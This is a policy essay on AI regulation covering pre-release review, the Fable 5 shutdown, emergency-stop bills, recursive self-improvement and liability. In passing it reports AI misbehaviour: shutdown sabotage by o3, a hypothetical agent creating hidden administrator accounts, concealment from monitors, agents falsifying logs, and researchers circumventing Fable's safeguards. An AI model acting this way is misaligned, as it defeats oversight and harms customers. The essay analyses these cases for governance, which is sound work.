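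Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls notable because the White House opposes regulation. The founding members include the FRONTIER Act's two best-known backers, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. The members disagree widely about what to do. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants to pause advanced AI development, while Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for the AI industry, has endorsed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey.

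### Capture and the movement of staff

Campaign money is the most visible way to influence legislators. In December 2025 Jeffries set up a House Democratic commission on AI after Johnson refused to revive a bipartisan task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts*. The news site The Lever later examined the campaign finances of the commission's five members and found that political funds, executives and investors linked to AI had given them outsized support, as Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports. Four of the five have since joined the new caucus.

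Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so donations are not proof that anyone changed a vote. The money may have more effect on politicians who see what happens to the industry's opponents. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million in the summer of 2026 against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. After the November election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of the technology industry from chairing the relevant committees, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries*.

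In agencies, the main concern is that staff move between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, within months of leaving the government. Geoffrey Irving moved the other way, having worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British institute. People from AI companies bring knowledge that civil service training could not supply, and an agency that refused to hire them would not understand what it was regulating.

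The usual remedy is a waiting period before an official may work for a company she has regulated. A long wait makes recruitment harder, because a young researcher who could earn several times as much at a laboratory may not accept a public job that bars her from the industry for two years afterwards. Governments could make the restriction more acceptable by paying officials during it. They could also limit it to companies whose models the official had personally examined, although there are so few frontier developers that this might still rule out most of the good jobs.

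## Government review before release and the power to stop a model

Testers and investigators can tell a government that a model is dangerous, but they cannot block its release or withdraw it from use. Governments have, or could give themselves, five powers over a model's release, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Early access. The developer lets government testers use the model before release. They can warn the company, which remains free to ignore them.
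2. A waiting period. The developer must notify the government and wait for a fixed time. If officials do nothing, it can go ahead. American merger law works this way, with a standard wait of 30 days.
3. A licence. The developer cannot release the model until officials approve it, so if they do nothing, the model stays off the market.
4. An emergency order. Officials suspend or restrict a model at once because of imminent danger, even if millions of people already use it.
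5. A recall. The developer must take the model back from everyone who has it, including customers with their own copies.

Officials need a reason to stop a release under a waiting period, whereas a licence requires the developer to convince them that the model is safe enough. That is hard when nobody has agreed on what evidence would be sufficient.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the government early access to models only if developers volunteer it. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies must create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom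 the government and developers choose together.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners would normally get the model before the public does, so the government could have it for more than a month before public release. Much of the press coverage, including Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), described the 30 days as a period before public release. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

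BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared the earlier text would harm America's lead over China. If AI models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 19% in 30 days and 68% in 90, so the difference matters to a company whose rivals don't wait.

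The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) says that compulsory approval would probably require an act of Congress, except in the government's own purchasing rules. Several developers had already agreed in May to give early access to CAISI, the federal body that tests models, so the order partly formalised an existing practice.

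Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. The White House was still discussing it with companies that month, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. No final text seems to have been published since.

### How the government stopped Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced a model offline under a different law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

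On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

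Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its older models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government may also have had other reasons, since The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos.

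On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity.

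The episode is the best evidence so far of how a government stop works, and it shows that the United States can already force a model offline within hours. But export law is a poor tool for this, because if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using the model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. Diversion means controlled technology reaching the wrong hands, which is only part of what makes a model dangerous.

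The stop also made the voluntary framework seem closer to mandatory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government "allowed" OpenAI to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

### Permission in China, withdrawal in Europe

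China requires something close to a licence for some generative AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies do this before launch. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers check the model's answers to 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

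China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of services without halting its industry. It is less useful as evidence about catastrophic risk, because the standard's first category of unacceptable content is material that violates "core socialist values", and a bank of questions reveals little about what an agent will do over several days. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

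The European Union does not approve general-purpose models before release. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw or recall a model or restrict its availability, and to fine a developer that refuses. The developer has at least ten working days to comment first, except in urgent cases, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

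The AI Act sets a loose standard for stopping a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can restrict or recall a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality should prevent a recall over a trivial fault. The Commission's power covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

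### Three American proposals for emergency orders

Two bills in Congress and California's November recommendations would create emergency powers designed for AI. The first bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarises the power it would create. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the second, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July and plans to push for it in the next Congress. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the state's proposed power. The table also includes the Commission's power for comparison.

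| Text | Who decides | On what evidence | Duration and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Determination that a "covered incident" has occurred | No expiry date; 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, 60 days to go to a federal appeals court |
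| California recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control | Until the imminent danger has passed; developer can ask a court to suspend the order |
| EU AI Act (law) | European Commission | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit; EU courts |

The two federal bills differ most over timing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act before anyone is hurt and could stop a model's development or internal use as well as its release. The House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, a model that creates such a chance today already poses a "present" risk, even if the disaster is years away, so the word "imminent" limits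 the Secretary very little.

The Kill Switch Act has the opposite fault, because an incident must already have happened. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covered incidents include:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage;
- a model concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system;
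- a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers are much easier to meet than the injury thresholds in California's current reporting law. But they exclude events during "structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that its agents attacked Hugging Face during such testing.

The bill may also fail to cover new models. A company qualifies only if the AI technology in question earned it at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, a model released this year could not qualify, however dangerous it was. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could fix this when writing the detailed definitions.

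A company under an order from the Homeland Security Secretary would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for lacking the means to shut a model down.

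### Heron from alarm to restart

Suppose California has enacted the recommendations. Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, answers questions, writes code and runs agents that manage customers' cloud accounts.

On Monday a licensed verifier discovers that Heron's agents have created hidden administrator accounts at 40 customers and are sharing the passwords with one another. It sends its unredacted findings to the state. Officials ask the company to stop the agents, but it calls the accounts a bug and promises a fix by Friday. This refusal matters legally because, according to CalMatters, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system.

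The officials need compelling evidence, and a second team reproduces the behaviour that afternoon. Nobody has been hurt, and the hidden accounts may not threaten a catastrophe, but the state can also act on a serious risk of losing human control. The officials must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, so they suspend the agents and leave the chat service running. The order takes effect at once, and the company can carry it out within minutes because the state has already made it prove that it can shut the model down.

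On Tuesday the company asks a judge to suspend the order. The agents stay off while she decides. She has to weigh engineers' conflicting interpretations of the logs, which she probably can't read herself, so she would need her own technical adviser. Suppose she leaves the order in place.

By the following Monday, the company has found that a recent change in training rewarded agents for keeping access to accounts. It reverses the change and deletes the hidden accounts. The verifier then runs 300 test sessions and sees no recurrence. If the fault still occurred in 1% of sessions, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. But 300 tests would probably miss a fault that occurred in one session in a thousand, which at a million sessions a day would mean a thousand cases daily. The officials therefore let the agents return to a few customers first, with close monitoring, and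 then to everyone. The Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its safety guidance.

Deciding when to let a stopped model restart is likely to be the hardest decision. The state must rescind the order once the imminent danger has passed, but officials may wait too long because they could be blamed for a disaster if they act too early, while another week's delay harms thousands of customers they never meet. Legislators could counter this by making orders expire unless officials renew them with fresh evidence. A restraining order that an American federal court issues without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the same limit would suit an order to stop an AI model.

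### What a shutdown can reach

A shutdown works best on a model that runs only in data centres its developer controls. Customers' agents stop too, even if they run on the customers' own computers, because they have to contact the model for every decision. Ordinary programs the agents have already installed keep running, and Heron's hidden accounts would still have worked until somebody deleted them. Developers also sell models through cloud companies, so a shutdown order has to reach those companies as well.

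The switch should cut off the model's servers without relying on the model to comply. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs after being told to allow itself to be shut down. That model is now old and the tests were artificial, but a developer can avoid the problem by using a switch the model can't interfere with.

Copied weights are much harder to stop. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

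8 × 10^12 bits / 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

A thief could therefore copy the whole model in about 13 minutes. A single server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has enough memory to run it. An emergency order can stop the original, but police or intelligence agencies would have to find the copy. Good security before a theft is far more useful than any power to stop a model afterwards.

A government cannot recall open weights once they are published. It can order the developer to take down the download page and forbid companies to offer the model as a service. This would reduce casual use, but saved copies would still work. The last useful moment to intervene is before publication, so the case for prior review is stronger for open weights than for models on a developer's servers.

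### Hospitals and other users

When Heron is stopped, a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' records loses the service too, even though it has done nothing wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries cancelled operations. A sudden shutdown of a widely used model could do similar damage, particularly if staff had forgotten how to work without it.

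When Fable 5 went offline, developers found automated work frozen halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios. There is more careful evidence from Italy, where the data protection authority caused a four-week suspension of ChatGPT in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also increased. Programmers adapted quickly, but they could find substitutes, and a hospital with only one approved system could not.

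The Kill Switch Act directs the Homeland Security Secretary to consider less drastic steps than a full shutdown. Developers could slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout June, which gave many Fable customers a fallback. An older version doesn't help if it has the same fault. Hospitals would be safer if they had a backup from a different developer, tested it on ordinary working days, and planned for working without any AI. They could also run an open-weight model on their own servers, which would protect patients from a mistaken order because no official could switch the model off remotely. The lack of a remote off switch also makes dangerous open models hard to stop.

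### Objections to giving governments these powers

Governments might use a shutdown to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the June order against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the administration for months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk after it failed to agree with him on how the Pentagon could use Claude. No public evidence shows that the Fable directive was retaliation, but outsiders could not check because the letter gave no reasons. Fortune (2026) noted that investors also had to consider another possible shutdown as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

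The government can already stop a model under export rules, so Congress could reduce this danger with a new law that requires written reasons, evidence that a judge can examine and a prompt hearing. The law would help only if it also limited the government's power under the export rules. If Congress merely added a separate emergency order, a hostile administration could use whichever power had fewer safeguards.

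The risk of delay is a stronger argument against licences than against emergency orders. A licensing office with too few testers could hold up harmless models for months, which would hurt new companies much more than the largest developers. A short waiting period limits the delay because the developer can release the model if officials miss the deadline, but an overworked office will then let some dangerous models through.

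The White House said in June that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down a licensing requirement for publishing encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest against a licence to publish open weights, and weaker against an order to stop agents from breaking into computers, which regulates conduct. Whether a chatbot's ordinary output counts as protected speech is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat it as such.

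A stop of a few days is unlikely to decide a race between countries, but the nineteen-day stop sent customers to Chinese models. A stop is easiest to justify when the model can do something dangerous that others cannot. Officials should therefore test rival models before they issue an order, or immediately afterwards if there is no time. In June, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit demonstration and stayed available throughout the stop.

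## Limits on using AI to develop AI

Developers usually use their most capable model internally before releasing it, and much of that use is for building the next model. AI agents write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. Rules that take effect on public release, such as requirements to publish model reports, can miss this stage entirely.

Using AI to do AI research could also leave less time for every other rule to work. A law can take two years to come into force. In that time, models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can handle) would grow 64-fold if they doubled every four months, but 4,096-fold if automated research cut the doubling time to two months. Nobody has reported a jump of that size, but the possibility explains why some legislators want separate rules for using AI to develop AI. In a June blog post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called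 for a "brake pedal" for AI that can improve itself (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California has yet to address.

### How much of the research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because agents can take on a quarter of the work without doubling the overall pace, particularly if the remaining work is harder or has to wait for chips.

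Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution. The company also has reasons to want a higher number, because investors like progress, and a lower one, because regulators may not. OpenAI also measures its own agents' research work. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's review of Anthropic's internal data this autumn.

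### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up without any more researchers or chips. Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given ability. Greater efficiency produces more capable models, and those models help find further improvements. But the easy discoveries come first, so each new one tends to be harder. In the simplest version, progress accelerates by itself if

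s + c × r > 1

In the sum s + c × r, s is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements caused directly by 1% more efficiency, c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency, and r is the percentage rise in the rate of improvements from 1% more capability. With invented values of 0.6 for s, 0.5 for c and 0.4 for r, the total is 0.8. Models keep improving, but the growth rate falls unless the company adds people or chips. If better research agents raise r to 1, the total becomes 1.1 and the growth rate rises without more people or chips.

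To compare the model with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point gain raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers report that AI speeds them up. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but they see ample evidence that the productivity gain per point has been rising and do not rule out such acceleration in the near future.

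A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. The model shows that even fully automated research can slow down as discoveries get harder. Research can also hit a bottleneck if AI can improve only part of the process. For example, if training an AI system involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, eliminating the cost of that process just halves the total. Progress would then speed up briefly before slowing, but a spurt of a year or two could still be too fast for a legislature to respond in time.

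### Disclosure and audits

The mildest rule is SB 53's existing requirement that large developers regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not require them to report how much research AI does. A company whose agents ran half its experiments could comply without saying so, unless its own assessment had treated this as a catastrophic risk. The default interval of three months is also long. If time horizons doubled every two months, they would nearly triple between summaries.

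In November California's expert panel proposed that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. This would fill a real gap. To estimate how much a given amount of research effort achieves, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They measure the growth of effort as

g = Σ (share of spending × growth rate)

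The sum covers human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing that runs AI models as researchers. No public data exist for the last of these. Suppose the three take 30%, 50% and 20% of spending, and that staff grow 2.5-fold a year, experimental computing 3.3-fold and efficiency 3.5-fold. Raising the assumed growth in computing for AI researchers from threefold to tenfold a year then lowers the estimated return to research by almost a fifth. A single figure from each developer on this computing would therefore improve everyone's forecasts. However, it would reveal little about what the agents were doing, and a company could make it look lower by recording research computing as customer service or testing.

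Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would instead make developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" as an incident, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan's approach looks more useful, because the word "unsafe" in Cantwell's framework lets developers decide whether they have anything to report.

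### Caps and bans

California's panel would go beyond disclosure and give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The proposal does not specify what officials would cap. They might limit how much computing a developer gives its research agents, which an auditor can measure fairly easily. But if the computing needed for the same work fell by two-thirds each year, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much research after two years. Officials could instead limit what agents may do without a person's approval, which would address the danger more directly but be much harder to check.

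Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. According to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a number of federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled technical safeguards could face criminal penalties. Because the prohibition depends on a model's capabilities, it could apply to a developer that never used the model for research. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, would ban recursive self-improvement and superintelligence outright.

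The strictest proposal in bill form is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, broadly meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental work or could overpower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that these rules would require companies to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before public deployment. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

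Crowell & Moring describes the bill as barring the release of superintelligence, but according to the sponsors' summary it also bars development. A ban on release alone would let a company run such a system in its own data centre indefinitely. The later approval step is a weaker limit on internal use. It comes before public deployment, so any control over a model's earlier work inside the company would have to come from the plan and the department's monitoring.

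Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, among them a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The same article gave it long odds in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Trump could still veto a new version, and he told the United Nations in September that he would "encourage" superintelligence. (He was using the word for AI in general.)

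### Whether a coding assistant would break the law

An assistant built on a general-purpose frontier model could write 80% of a laboratory's code, including the code for training its own successor. Engineers would choose the projects, review the changes and decide when to train. The assistant would stay within its permitted systems and stop when told to. Whether these proposals would cover this assistant depends on which definition applies.

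*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they later introduced said "exceeds" and "most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Roll Call also describes a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring instead lists abilities in the definition of superintelligence itself, starting with the ability to accelerate AI research and development.

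| Wording | Source | Does it cover the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Sanders and Casar, early September | Arguably, because the underlying model may match people at many tasks |
| Exceeds human performance across most domains | Orlando Advocate, 23 September | Probably not, unless the underlying model does so |
| Can accelerate AI research and development | Crowell & Moring | Yes |
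| Can modify its own functions | Roll Call | Unclear; it writes code for its successor |
| Can design its own successor without human input | California, as quoted by Random Lengths News | No, because engineers direct and review the work |

If the ability to accelerate research were enough by itself, the bill would ban the assistant, and perhaps much simpler programs that help engineers find faults. If a system had to meet every criterion, the bill would allow one that greatly accelerated research but obeyed every instruction to stop. Casar's account suggests a reading in between. He told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and his press statement refers to AI developing new AI "instead of humans". On that reading, the assistant would be legal as long as the engineers remained in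 charge. A crime that carries 20 years in prison needs a clearer boundary, partly because American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid.

California's definition has the opposite weakness, because a developer could escape it by keeping a few people involved. If agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and ten engineers each spend eight hours reviewing them, each experiment gets less than five minutes of human attention. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the whole process of AI research as one system, points out that the feedback loop can be nearly closed even when many people take part, as long as they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. The number of people involved therefore doesn't show how strong the loop is.

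A law could instead use the speed of AI progress to trigger a cap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included such a test in its "critical" level for self-improvement, which a model would reach if it brought about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. This test is easier to defend in court than one based on "superintelligence", but a developer would meet it only after several months of very fast progress. The trigger would work better if developers had to disclose their use of research agents much earlier.

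### Objections and replies

The main practical objection to a ban on using AI to develop AI is that this use is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Software has helped people write software for decades, and a laboratory's engineers may use the same coding assistant to fix the payroll system and to redesign a training run. A ban has to distinguish the two uses precisely, because people may go to prison for violating it. The boundary can be rougher in a disclosure rule, which could cover only agents that run experiments on large numbers of chips and so leave out autocomplete and the payroll system.

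Safety researchers use the same agents, for example to search a model for flaws or to read the enormous logs that other agents produce. A cap that stopped this work could make models more dangerous. An exemption for safety research would help, but companies would be tempted to stretch it to cover commercial work, since the two can overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its value to customers. Officials could reserve part of a computing cap for safety work and have an outside auditor check how the company used that part.

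The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) calls banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. This is a serious argument against banning superintelligence or pausing all advanced development, but a weaker one against a cap on research agents, since hospitals could keep using existing models. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that raise economic output. If automated research mainly improves the narrow abilities, the public would lose less from a cap than ITIF fears, but the loss would be greater if the gains spread to everything else.

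The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. An American cap would not bind a Chinese developer, and the harm from falling behind grows with the danger that justifies the cap. A rival whose models' time horizons double every four months would extend them 2.8-fold during a six-month American pause, or eightfold if automated research had cut the doubling time to two months. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, and his bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

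Disclosure and audits largely avoid this objection. The government would also learn from them how close American companies were to self-sustaining progress, which it would need to know before deciding whether to pause or race.

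## Fines, lawsuits and liability

A company may find it cheaper to break a rule than to follow it, so the duties described so far need penalties behind them. A fine deters a company if

p × F > G

Here F is the fine, p is the chance that officials catch the company, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

The maximum fines vary enormously. The last column of the table shows how long a hypothetical company with $70 billion in yearly revenue would take to earn the amount of each fine. The federal figure comes from the June draft of the FRONTIER Act and may differ in the bill introduced in July.

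| Text | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Under 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under 8 minutes; about 23 minutes |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | $1 million per violation per day | Under 2 days, for one violation lasting a year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days ($2.1 billion) |

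Suppose Heron's developer is this large and skips the outside tests promised in its safety framework to release the model a week early. If the extra week brings in $50 million of profit, the company would still be $49 million better off after paying a single maximum fine under SB 53, so the fine would not deter it even if the Attorney General were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine would deter the company if p exceeded 2.4%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so in practice p would have to be higher.

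Small fines are especially ineffective at enforcing reporting duties. If reporting an incident would expose a company to $50 million in lawsuits, and officials have a 10% chance of discovering an incident it hides, hiding it costs an average of $5.1 million under SB 53, which is 10% of the combined $50 million in lawsuits and $1 million fine. The fine would have to exceed $450 million before reporting became cheaper.

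How a court counts violations can matter more than the amount for each one. California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Counted the same way, a false safety claim sent to a million Californians could in principle cost a company more than the EU's maximum, while quietly skipping one test may count as only one violation.

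### Making a company pay for harm

A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone is harmed, while liability makes it compensate the people it harms, even if no AI law forbade what it did. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, broadly protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts. According to *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026), most people agree that the law does not protect AI companies from suits over what their own models produce.

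Suppose a customer tells one of Heron's agents to cut its cloud computing bill, and the agent breaks into another firm's account and wrecks its database. That firm has several possible claims against the developer.

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Under a well-known test set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, omitting a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If monitoring would have cost $2 million and removed a 5% chance of $100 million in damage, an expected loss of $5 million, the developer should have paid for it. In California, an audit to a recognised standard could help the developer show that it took reasonable care.

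Product liability concerns a product's design more than its maker's conduct. In many American states, the injured party must show that a safer design was feasible. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Courts reserve this for activities such as blasting, which are dangerous even when done properly. A legislature would probably have to extend it to frontier AI.

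Fault is hard to prove when an agent chose its own steps. Nobody at the company ordered the break-in, and the developer will say that nobody could have predicted it. Each published incident weakens that defence, because a victim generally has to show only that this kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

Cause may be harder to prove. The developer holds the logs, and agents can falsify them. American civil courts also usually require proof that a failure more likely than not caused the harm. If better monitoring would have stopped 40% of such break-ins, every victim could lose, including the 40% whose break-ins it would have prevented.

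Lawsuits are also difficult because cyberattacks often cost businesses money without damaging anything they own. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. Shops that lost sales because Heron's agent disabled their payment provider might face the same obstacle.

Contracts can also shift the cost of an AI's mistakes to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms cannot stop someone outside the contract from suing the provider, but they could leave a customer paying for a mistake it could not have prevented.

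Legislators have begun to address these problems. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates only individuals, so the firm with the wrecked database could not use it. In the United States, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, even for purely financial harm. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) adds that the draft would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

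### California's suit against OpenAI

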